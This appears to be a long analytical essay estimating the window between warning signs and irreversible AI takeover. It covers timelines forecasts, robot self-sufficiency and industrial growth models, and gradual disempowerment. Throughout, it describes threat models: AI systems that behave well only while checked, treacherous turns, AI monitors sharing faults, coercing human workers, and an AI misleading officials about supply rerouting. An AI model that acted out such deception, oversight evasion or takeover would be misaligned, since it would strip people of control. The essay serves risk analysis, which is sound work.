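The low numbers might mean that the agents rarely do anything dangerous. They also mean that people depend on AI monitors to choose what they see. OpenBrain has the same arrangement in *AI 2027*, where older models check the work of newer ones until the older models can no longer understand it.

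Claude also writes most of Anthropic's code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reported a share of 80% in June 2026, and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reported over 90%.

Who decides what to research next is probably a better measure of control than who writes the code. The Next Web reports that Anthropic tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude picked the better step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. People are more likely to choose badly at difficult points, so the test may overstate Claude's ability. Even so, a researcher whose choice is worse than Claude's nearly two times out of three has an obvious reason to start accepting its suggestions.

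Anthropic has warned that rare cases of misalignment could build up in self-improving systems, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them," The Decoder reports. The company wants the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. All of these numbers concern research inside one company, an early stage on both Cotra's path and the one in *AI 2027*. They don't measure how far governments or armies depend on the same models.

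### Forecasts of the time remaining

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts on November 10, 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all of the group's forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather keep it and fire every human researcher than have the world's best researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

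Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which puts this measure five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given that result less than a 4% chance.

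But METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and the lower end of that range would mean a much smaller change. Outsiders can't narrow the range themselves because Anthropic removed most of the underlying evidence. Lifland and colleagues tried several other methods, most of which point to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

The group's forecasts have moved in both directions. In July 2025, it pushed its dates back by about a year and a half. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), published in February 2026, found that progress on the measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's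 median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. A government that had planned around any of these forecasts would have had to change its plan within months.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In a November 2026 discussion with Kokotajlo, hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion in the next three years at 10–20% and gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. Kokotajlo put the chance of the explosion above 50%.

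Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, traces the gap to whether AI could keep improving AI through better software alone if a company's supply of computers and real-world data were fixed. Kokotajlo thinks it probably could, and that current weaknesses, such as how much data models need, would then disappear fairly quickly. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give much credence to such improvement continuing for many rounds before it fades.

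They agreed that the difference was not enormous and that the world needed a plan either way. Even by Erdil's numbers, the chance of an explosion before 2030 is about one in six.

A later arrival would not by itself lengthen the window, though. If the events of *AI 2027* began in 2035 and happened at the same speed, people would still have four months, but they would have had eight more years to decide who should be allowed to see a memo like the one about Agent-4 and what should happen when someone writes one. Erdil's view would lengthen the window only if slower software progress also slowed the steps between the first sign and the point of no return. It probably would, because Agent-4 could then take years instead of two months to design a successor.

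### Whether adoption takes decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect all of this to go much more slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world only as fast as people and organizations adopted them. After a method is invented, somebody has to turn it into a product, and users then have to change how they work. Factory owners took decades to get much benefit from electric motors because they had to rebuild their factories around the new source of power.

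In slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to occur "over decades." He concludes that there is work to do on catastrophic risk but that the world is on track.

The argument bears on the deployment bottleneck that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. They think institutions will be most cautious where mistakes would do the most harm, so an AI would have to perform well in minor jobs before anyone gave it important ones. Armies and ministries would then take many years to come to depend on it. Even if a group of agents controlled an AI company, the government would have a long time to notice and cut the power.

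An AI company can use its own models without any of these delays. The people who build the models can start using them the same day, without a procurement contract, and can often check the results by running the code. This helps explain why Claude's share of Anthropic's research grew so quickly. An AI company could lose control of its research while most of the economy was still running pilot projects.

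*AI 2027* depicts slow adoption of AI in much of the wider economy, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. In the story, procurement rules slow the Pentagon's use of AI in 2026, and unemployment rises by only one percentage point in the year to October 2027, although the period between warning and irreversibility has already begun by then.

A reader who uses AI every day at work objected to Patel that nothing like an explosion was visible there. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) accepted much of this, having argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. Both observations can be accurate even if a change has begun inside AI companies, since someone in an ordinary office would be among the last to see it.

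Slow adoption across the economy could also hide fast adoption by a few people. Agent-5 gains most of its political influence from conversations with senior officials, who need only an account and a video link. A survey might find that 95% of government offices had barely changed, even if the people running them consulted the same system every day. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much stronger for weapons, because connecting AI to them takes longer. But officials who already trusted the system could shorten the approval process, as they do in the story once they fear that China is doing the same.

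A long trial in minor jobs would reveal incompetence much more reliably than hostility, since an AI planning a treacherous turn would behave well throughout. The trial would still give people time to improve their detection methods, which may be its greatest value.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that AI must therefore resemble past technologies. Unlike electric motors, AI can help design better versions of itself and advise organizations on whether to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments promote the spread of AI and make society more resilient. Faster adoption would bring the last stage of Cotra's path closer if everyone relied on one company's models. Adoption would be safer if agencies used several unrelated models and could keep working without any one of them.

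Paul Christiano questions whether the bottleneck would hold back a sufficiently capable system. In an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he put the chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year at one in three, unless development slows. He also argued that people would have very little chance of controlling some systems trained entirely inside a data center. Such a system would need much less help from officials than Agent-5 does, so the wait for governments to adopt it would offer correspondingly little protection.

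Christiano wants companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. If China stole a superintelligence partway through its development, American companies might feel unable to slow down even after seeing their own models go wrong. OpenBrain's committee faces similar pressure and votes to continue.

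## How long AI would need to replace human industry

A superintelligence that had defeated every government would still run on chips in buildings that need power, cooling and repair, and people do nearly all of that work today. The main argument for a window of months or years starts from this dependence. Before an AI could do without people, it would need its own power stations, mines, chip factories and robots, which take a long time to build and are difficult to hide. Until then, people could in principle stop it by refusing to work for it.

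### What AI would need to survive without people

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra proposed a precise version of this condition in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The population includes the AI systems and all the machines and industry that support them.

At a minimum, robots would have to maintain the power grid, the data centers and one another. To grow, they would also have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centers and power stations. An AI population that lasted for centuries would have to replace materials that ran out and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

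AI would need to be in place to do all this, as well as know how. If people still ran every power station, there might be no robots there to take over on the day the people died, even if AI were able to do the work. Cotra expects only a short delay between ability and use, because AI companies and chip makers will race to automate their own work. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical obstacles would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

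A later post in Planned Obsolescence defines levels of automation for an industry. Machines reach "adequacy" when they could produce some output without people, however slowly, and "supremacy" when removing the people would increase output. Farming is nowhere near adequacy, because its tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle without people. To be self-sufficient, AI needs only adequacy, but in every industry it depends on.

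### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published by the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not to happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. He also sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

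Lee relies mainly on how slowly robots have spread. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots were delivering lunches, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though Lee doesn't think the hardware needed any major breakthrough. Waymo has driverless cars that work, but he expects it will be years before most taxis are driverless.

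Factories already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots aren't very useful. Cotra suspects the main problem is the AI that controls them. If so, better AI could make the existing bodies useful fairly quickly. Lee thinks the bodies aren't good enough either, especially the hands. Dancing is quite easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force. Human hands have many touch sensors that help with this.

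In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, doubts that hands will hold robots back for long. He points out that amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. Lee partly agrees. He thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people fitted larger knobs to machines.

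Reliability is harder to work around. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. Breakdowns also slow the growth of a robot population. Suppose robots could build enough new ones to double their number every year if none wore out. If they lasted only about 17 months on average, losses would match production and their number would not grow.

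Lee also asks what would happen if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra answers that companies will already have trained AI on this knowledge, since automating chip production would be very profitable. If they haven't, she says, AI might learn well enough to work it out by trial and error. Lee isn't sure the profits would be that large, because he expects chip factories have already automated most of their routine work.

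Cotra and Lee disagree most about how many people would still have to help. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could manage with a few thousand people doing the work robots can't. Lee thinks the number is more likely to be in the tens of millions, because that work is spread around the world. Even if robots did 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody would have to be there to do the rest. Others would have to climb telephone poles and crawl through narrow spaces to connect cables.

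Lee expects companies to stop just short of full automation. A specialized robot that does 95–99% of a job, with a person to bring it parts and repair it, may stay cheaper than a humanoid robot that does everything. This seems to me his best argument. Cotra expects profit to drive automation, but profit gives companies little reason to automate the last 1%, and AI is not self-sufficient until that work is automated too.

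### Three stages of industrial growth

Lee and Cotra disagree mostly about when robots will be able to do everything. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Davidson and Hadshar, addresses the separate question of how fast the robots would multiply after that. It divides the growth into three stages.

The first stage needs hardly any new robots. AI directs human workers, who wear cameras and microphones so that it can see what they are doing and advise them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold:

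| Source of the gain | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| Average workers become about as productive as the best | About 2 times |
| Average firms become as well organized as the best | About 3 times |
| Office workers who have lost their jobs to AI take up manual work | About 2 times |

A shorter version of *The Industrial Explosion* from June 2025 expects this gain within a few years. Multiplying the three factors probably overstates the gain. The best workers tend to work at the best firms, so the first two factors may overlap, and twice as many manual workers would need more tools and materials.

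In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and build more robots. Few individual robots could copy themselves, but a large set of factories could make all the parts and machines for another set like it. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long a doubling would take if AI could control robots as well as people control their bodies.

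Davidson and Hadshar's preferred method compares the value of what factories produce with the value of the factories themselves. In 2022, US manufacturing produced about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (the note gives both figures in billions, which must be a mistake). If all that output were new factories and equipment, manufacturing could reproduce itself in about two years. Working day and night would roughly make up for the human labor that this comparison leaves out. Better management by AI might then shorten the time by a factor of two to four, so they settle on an estimate of about a year or less.

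The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would earn $240,000 a year, so a robot costing $100,000 would pay for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots every five months would mean building new factories in weeks, which would be extremely expensive, if possible at all. Allowing for this raises the estimate to between one and two years. Replacing human engineers with cheaper AI labor lowers it to about a year.

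Davidson and Hadshar call their estimates rough. They put the doubling time at around a year in the main text but at "a few years" at the end of the appendix.

They expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, they estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times for each doubling of the growth rate. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first of these took a year, ten would take about 5.4 years, compared with ten years at a constant growth rate. The third stage, in which machines become very small, could be faster still.

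### What US industry data imply

Binder reaches a similar doubling time from much more detailed data. US government statisticians compile tables of what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity and ore used to make aluminum and the aluminum used to make aircraft. The latest detailed tables cover 402 industries in 2017. Other tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns.

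Binder replaces the workers in these tables with robots and computers, and then calculates how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested everything it produced. For an economy that makes only one product, the calculation would be

growth rate = (output − materials used up − equipment worn out) ÷ equipment in use.

Suppose $1 of equipment produces $1 of goods a year. Replacing the materials and energy used takes 30 cents of that, and replacing worn-out equipment takes 10 cents. The other 60 cents can go into new equipment, so the economy grows at 60% a year and doubles in about 14 months. With 402 industries, calculating the growth rate also requires finding the mix of steel, machinery, electricity and everything else that lets all the industries grow at the same rate.

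Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double about once a year, with no new technology beyond the AI and robots themselves. The present economy grows far more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of its output. It has little reason to build more factories because there would be nobody to work in them.

Binder's more technical *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* puts the doubling time at nine months if factories never stop, and at 1.2 years if they run as hard as they could in a national emergency. These figures allow for construction delays and poorer ores. If people also consume a reasonable share of the output, the doubling time rises to between 1.2 and 2.2 years. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* leaves out offices, canteens and other things that only human workers need, and assumes cheaper machines that wear out sooner. These changes shorten the doubling time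 to between four and eight months.

Forethought and Binder agree on about a year, but this is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. Binder was one of two people who suggested Forethought's preferred method to its researchers, and both estimates assume that machines have already replaced people everywhere in production. Lee objects to that assumption, and neither calculation tests it.

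An economy also couldn't grow that fast at first, because today's factories make too many consumer goods and too few machines and metals. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models this shift in production and finds that machinery output could double within months. Electricity output would take about four years to double, because power stations are expensive and the industry is already large, and about two more years to double again.

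Starting with a small investment would not delay the growth by much. In a simplified version of the model, investing 13% of national income in automated industry doubles total output in about five years, and investing 0.1% doubles it in about twelve. A government that cut the investment by more than 99% would therefore delay the doubling by only about seven years.

The economists Jones and Tonetti expect much slower growth from automation. In their preliminary model, output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would be without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060. Even after machines do most of the work, the tasks that people still do improve slowly and hold back growth. The result depends heavily on how fast tasks become automated. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate that rate and plan to revise the estimate.

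Binder replies to this kind of objection that people who lose their jobs can move to the tasks that remain. If one task in twenty still needed people, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of them. This is a reasonable answer about growth but not about self-sufficiency, because an economy twenty times its present size would still stop if people refused to do the remaining tasks.

Chips could be a similar problem. One commenter under Part 1 thought that advanced chip production might well be the main bottleneck, because the industry is complex and slow to expand. Binder doubted this, since chips are a small share of the equipment the economy needs, but had not studied the question in detail. A shortage of the best chips would matter more to an AI trying to survive than to the economy as a whole, because the AI could not run without them.

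### What limits robot production now

Robot production today is tiny compared with what these models require. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. Denain and Rivière don't expect that pace to be a reliable guide to future growth, because doubling is easy at such low numbers and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Production of four-legged robots, which already do useful work such as inspection, doubles every ten months. Production of factory robot arms, a mature product, doubles about every eight years.

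Denain and Rivière compared the parts in each robot with the world's current output of those parts. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful. The tightest limit comes from precision gears called reducers, which turn the fast, weak spin of a motor into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Factories make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a typical humanoid uses six, which limits production to 500,000 robots a year even if no other industry buys any. Humanoid production would reach that limit after five doublings, which would take two and a half years at the current pace.

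The supply of reducers can grow, since making them doesn't require the extreme precision or clean rooms that chipmaking does, and Chinese manufacturers are already expanding. Denain and Rivière think output could grow by 10 to 30 times by 2030 if demand suddenly soared. But robots with very dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers each, so better hands would mean fewer robots for a while.

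Building new factories would cause an initial delay. With unlimited funding, a robot factory would take 6–9 months to build in China and at least two years in most Western countries. Converting an existing car factory can take only 6–10 months.

Denain and Rivière suppose that demand for humanoid robots jumps at the end of 2027 because robots become able to do most manual work. They think that by the end of 2030, producing 1.5–3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable, 5–10 million is plausible, and more than 15 million would take unusual luck. They assume that ordinary human managers and workers run the expansion, and they leave out robots that help to build robots, which would speed up the expansion after the first few waves.

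### From robot numbers to a window

Self-sufficiency is the point of no return for one particular action, refusing to work for the AI. The window formula roughly estimates how long that action would remain available, but of its inputs, the studies above supply only the doubling time.

We assume that people could recognize the danger when there are 100,000 capable robots, about six times the number of humanoid robots that companies made in 2025. The final number of robots is much harder to choose. Cotra talks of millions and Lee of 100 million to a billion, so the table gives three possibilities. It uses doubling times of one year, as Forethought and Binder estimate, and six months, which matches both the current trend for humanoids and the middle of the range in Binder's Part 3.

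| Robots needed for self-sufficiency | Window if robots double every year | Window if robots double every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 6.6 years | 3.3 years |
| 100 million | 10 years | 5 years |
| 1 billion | 13.3 years | 6.6 years |

Even the shortest of these windows is more than 40 times as long as the 26 days available to respond to the self-copying AI described earlier. Other methods give similar estimates. Lee expects 10 to 20 years between a good working prototype and 100 million or more cheap, reliable robots. If humanoid production reached Denain and Rivière's figure of 10 million a year at the end of 2030 and then doubled annually, there would be 100 million robots by late 2033, about six years after the jump in demand.

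### Control could come before self-sufficiency

People could use these years only if they could still refuse to work. An AI might take control and remove that option long before it could survive without them.

Self-sufficiency matters most in extinction scenarios, because an AI that killed everyone before it could maintain itself would probably shut down too. The Sociable's summary of RAND's report on whether AI could wipe out humanity lists the ability to survive without human maintainers among the requirements for doing so. An AI could instead take power and leave people alive and working. Cotra acknowledged this when she defined self-sufficiency, and warned against waiting for AI to reach it before adopting safety measures.

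Lee thinks AI could run a whole society a decade or more before robots could replace its workers at a reasonable cost. AI would make all the important decisions, and people wearing cameras and earpieces would follow its instructions. He hopes that nobody would put up with this. But in Forethought's first stage, companies would equip their workers in much the same way because it made them more productive. People might get used to taking instructions from AI at work long before anyone thought of it as a form of government.

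A strike against the AI would also hurt the strikers, because the grid that powers data centers powers hospitals and water pumps too. An AI that controlled the police or the food supply could punish anyone who stopped work, and this would be easier the fewer people it needed. Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people. She thinks that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough.

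Suppose an AI would need 20 million human workers now, and that this number halves every year. It would fall to 10,000 after about 11 years and to one after another 13. If an AI could reliably control 10,000 workers, the window for reversing a takeover would close more than a decade before the AI became self-sufficient. The steady halving is invented for illustration. The last few jobs might take much longer to automate, which would widen the gap between the window closing and self-sufficiency.

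Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI that had taken control from people would have no reason to hurry, since it would probably keep control permanently. If an AI took power in 2032 and finished replacing human industry in 2042, extinction might be impossible before 2042, but people's last chance to prevent it would have been in 2032.

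An AI that still depended on human labor would have to keep its workers alive and fit enough to work, which would give people some protection. If those workers could revolt successfully, the takeover would technically still be reversible. But they would have to organize while the AI was monitoring them, which is much harder than refusing to connect it to a power station today.

### A warning that looks like a boom

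The construction itself would be hard to miss. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about as much factory space as 20 of Tesla's plants in Texas. But the factories would look the same whether the AI running them was loyal or hostile.

Most people would probably welcome the industrial boom. Forethought expects cheap physical labor to make it possible to relieve hunger and disease and give everyone comforts that only the very rich have now. Binder thinks factories might even hire more people during the first few years, because the boom would make physical goods more valuable while robots were still scarce. If so, anyone watching for mass unemployment as a sign of danger would instead see factories hiring. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI builds its factories amid similar prosperity.

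There would also be few robots for most of the window. If 100 million were enough for self-sufficiency and their number doubled every year, there would be about 12.5 million three years before they reached that total, or one for every 650 people. A government that started to worry only at 25 million would have two of its ten years left.

Recognizing the danger early might not be enough either. Binder argues that if one US state banned the robots, the factories would move to a neighboring state, and that if America gave them up, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. A country that paused for two years to investigate its AI would have to trust its rivals to pause too. Visible growth should give people time to act, but it would also increase the production a country loses by pausing.

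Some signs would be harder to mistake for ordinary business. Cotra suggests that an AI trying to take over soon would take steps toward self-sufficiency, and that people could watch for them. Lee's argument about the last 1% suggests that one such step might be building costly machines for jobs that people do cheaply. A company has no commercial reason to build such machines, but an AI that planned to do without people would have a reason to. If AI systems kept recommending them for power stations and chip factories, people should investigate why.

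Cotra also wants researchers to map the whole process of making and running AI, work out how many people it still needs, and track that number over time. The number would be a better guide to the length of the window than a count of robots. A few thousand robots that could repair the machines in chip factories might greatly improve an AI's chances of surviving without people, while a million new robots that clean houses would make little difference.

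### Very small machines

An AI might avoid the slow work of building robots by using biology or very small machines. Cotra can imagine a superintelligence in a data center directing people and robots in laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. She finds it hard to confidently rule this out. Lee agrees that smart enough AI would probably find a way, but thinks a new approach like this could take decades to develop.

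Living things show how fast growth can be. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites duckweed, a floating plant that can double its mass in less than 48 hours, and a bacterium that can double in less than ten minutes. Davidson and Hadshar think bacteria may be too simple to build a modern economy, so they look at animals with brains. Fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks. The thousandfold growth that takes ten years in the table would take about 60 weeks if machines doubled as fast as rats, and a month if they doubled every three days.

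To replace human industry, an AI would need machines or organisms that do more than copy themselves quickly. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* notes that the fastest algae double every couple of hours but cannot generate electricity, form large stable structures or carry energy over long distances. An AI that ran on chips could not replace a power station with algae.

Larger machines could also multiply much faster than Binder's one-year estimate if engineers designed them for it. Part 4 describes a solar power system made of thin plastic film that lasts only a year. With abundant robot labor and some technology that nobody has yet used at scale, the energy supply could double in ten days to a month. Robots and chips have longer supply chains and might take longer to double. A commenter under Part 3 calculated that shrinking a self-copying machine shop to a fifth of its normal size would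 let it double in about five weeks.

Doubling every few weeks would shorten a ten-year window to about a year, but somebody would first have to design the machines and make them work. People could still notice and stop that research if they knew what it was for. Cotra has suggested that AI might eventually run on microscopic machines instead of chips, and that these machines could copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Such an AI would no longer need the power stations, mines and factories that make the industrial route visible.

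## Gradual loss of control with no clear threshold

People could lose control to AI even if no AI tried to take it. Companies, voters and officials could hand over one task after another, each time for a sensible reason, until people had little influence left over the economy or the government. This might take years or decades, far longer than the time available to stop a cyberattack or a coup, but no particular moment would seem like the time to act.

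### Why institutions serve people now

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) begins by asking why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The paper argues that a more important reason is that none of these systems can run without people. The influence this dependence gives people is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it disappear.

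In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labor, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Most people have money because companies need their work, and companies make what people want because people can pay for it. If AI did the work instead, most people would lose their main income, and companies would have less reason to make what people need. More and more production might serve other automated companies instead.

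Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. States funded by oil revenue can be less responsive to their citizens because they don't depend on them for taxes, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of a government funded by taxes from AI companies. Even a dictator has to keep soldiers and police reasonably content because they can refuse orders, but automated forces would remove that constraint.

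Culture depends on people too. An ideology that ruined its followers usually died out with them, but it could last much longer if AI systems wrote it and passed it on. An early and mostly harmless example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that emerged in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts became training data for later models. Llama 3.1, a model from a different company, could show the same behavior after a few lines of prompting.

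The obvious defense, using one system to correct another, might not work. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, for example. This would prevent poverty, but people would then depend on the government for their living when it no longer depended on them. Companies could also spend their AI profits on weakening the rules, as tobacco companies spent decades influencing laws and public attitudes. Any company or country that kept people in charge would risk losing to competitors that didn't.

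None of this requires a hostile AI, since every system could do exactly what its owner asked. People might grow richer for a long time while making fewer of the decisions that mattered, a condition Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. They fear it could become absolute disempowerment, in which automated businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can no longer afford necessities.

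### Christiano's two stories

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways people might lose control without a sudden coup by a single highly intelligent AI.

In the first story, AI becomes very good at achieving goals that people can measure, which differ slightly from what they want. For example, reported crime is easier to measure than actual crime. If a police force trained an AI to lower reported crime, the AI might learn to discourage people from reporting it. People would notice the early cases and choose better measures. But as AI took on harder problems, fewer people could tell whether good numbers reflected good results. People would still be getting richer, and well-informed people would honestly disagree about whether anything was wrong.

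In the second story, some AI systems come to seek influence. Developers keep the systems that perform well, and a system that wanted influence would perform well to get it. People would catch the systems that sought influence clumsily, leaving those that behaved whenever anyone was checking. Meanwhile, society would come to rely on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. After that point, the influence-seeking systems would have much less reason to cooperate. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might make a few of them fail, and those failures could set off others. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes gradual loss of control as smaller disruptions that accumulate and weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe.

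Systems from unrelated companies might fail together because their developers trained them in similar ways. *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023) describes a world in which AI runs factories and data centers, writes most code and does most of the monitoring of other AI. The monitoring would not help much if the monitors had the same fault. When Christiano gave the talk in February 2023, he thought people would probably be all right if every system trained with deep learning turned against them at that time. But AI has since come to write most of the code at companies such as Anthropic.

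Whether a society could recover depends on how long it can last without its automated systems and how long it would take to replace them. Suppose a country has enough food, fuel and medicine to last 30 days, and could go back to running its supply chains by hand in 20 days. If the time needed to go back grows by 10% a year as experienced staff retire, it will exceed 30 days in a little over four years. Nothing would look different when that happened, and the country could find out only by rehearsing the return to manual work.

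### Why the four moments have no dates

The first detectable sign could be almost anything, such as a fall in labor's share of income or a minister asking a chatbot for advice. But these are also normal effects of useful technology. Wages might even be misleading. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the first part of automation and then collapse before it is complete, so an economist monitoring them for signs of trouble would see improvement until quite late.

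Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring influence more directly, for instance by tracking AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the complexity of new laws. Nobody knows what level of any of these would be dangerous. Kulveit and colleagues list where such thresholds lie as an open research question, along with how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces them.

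It is also unclear who would have to understand the signs. A labor ministry might follow wages closely and a defense ministry might know how many of its decisions it had automated, but neither would be responsible for assessing the combined effect. By contrast, a July 2026 alert at OpenAI could go to someone with the power to stop a test.

No single action would be a complete response. Switching off a data center would not bring back the accountants and judges whose work its AI systems had taken over. Kulveit and colleagues propose limits on what AI may decide or own, but expect these to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a limit the more profit it costs them.

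Each institution would probably have its own point of no return. Courts could go back to human judges as long as enough trained lawyers remained. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared handing over most work to AI with hiring 100 billion employees. By then people would have no other way to get the work done, and the new workforce could stop them from changing course. Almost everyone doing anything in the world, counting the AI systems, would oppose the change.

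Because there is no clear threshold, estimates of the time between warning and irreversibility are loose. Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50% chance, on top of other dangers from AI, that people gradually hand over the Earth in a way that leads to extinction. Critch thinks this would most likely happen in the 2030s, with the last survivors dying in the 2040s.

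### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

An invented example shows how this can waste a window of many years. Suppose that gradually losing control would do 100 units of harm. Reversing course would do 5 units of harm today, and this figure grows by 40% a year as people come to rely on AI. Officials initially put the chance that the danger is real at 2%, and new evidence raises their estimate by three percentage points a year. They will act once the expected harm from losing control (the chance multiplied by 100) exceeds the harm from reversing course.

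| Years from now | Expected harm | Cost of reversing course |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 9.8 |
| 4 | 14 | 19.2 |
| 6 | 20 | 37.6 |
| 8 | 26 | 73.8 |

Each of these officials weighs the evidence sensibly, but acting never looks worthwhile to them. If the danger is real, reversing course would have been worth the money at any time in about the first nine years.

If better evidence added five points a year instead of three, acting would look worthwhile between about the first year and the fifth. Slower growth in dependence would help more. If the evidence still added three points a year but the cost grew by 20% a year instead of 40%, acting would look worthwhile from the second year to the tenth.

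Collingridge similarly recommended that, because people are bad at predicting harm, they should prefer technologies they could easily change later. For AI, that might mean keeping trained staff who can do the work and buying from several suppliers. Both cost money every year, even when nothing goes wrong. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* instead expects much of the work of managing gradual loss of control to come downstream, in how society absorbs AI and provides for people who lose their jobs. By Collingridge's argument, AI would be hardest to change at that stage.

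### Looking for drift from outside

AI companies keep much of what they know to themselves, so better evidence may have to come from outside them. In *Signals in the Noise* (June 2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues studied whether outsiders could detect a loss of control through open-source intelligence, which uses information anyone can obtain, such as public records, satellite images and internet data. They interviewed 14 specialists and built their analysis around two threat models.

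The first is a power-seeking agent, which escapes from its developer and gathers computers and money. The second, institutional compromise, is much closer to gradual disempowerment. An organization gives an AI legitimate access to its systems, and the AI slowly goes beyond what anyone intended. In Bollinger and colleagues' example, a defense ministry lets an AI manage military supplies. The AI reroutes deliveries to improve efficiency and gives plausible explanations when officials ask. Over six months, the supply chain comes to depend on its choices, and officials discover the problem only when a disruption during fighting leaves frontline troops short of supplies. Bollinger and colleagues think this could happen with AI that already exists.

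They list 12 signals and rate each for how easy it is to observe and how much it would reveal. These four bear most on gradual drift or rank among their priorities:

| Signal | Ease of observing | Value if observed |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations, shared by users, in which an AI deceives or disobeys | High | High |
| Work far more thorough than the task needs, or great skill spent on a trivial goal | High | High |
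| Traffic to the few providers that run the most capable models | Medium | High |
| Purchasing, budget and regulatory records that drift from an institution's stated aims | High | Medium |

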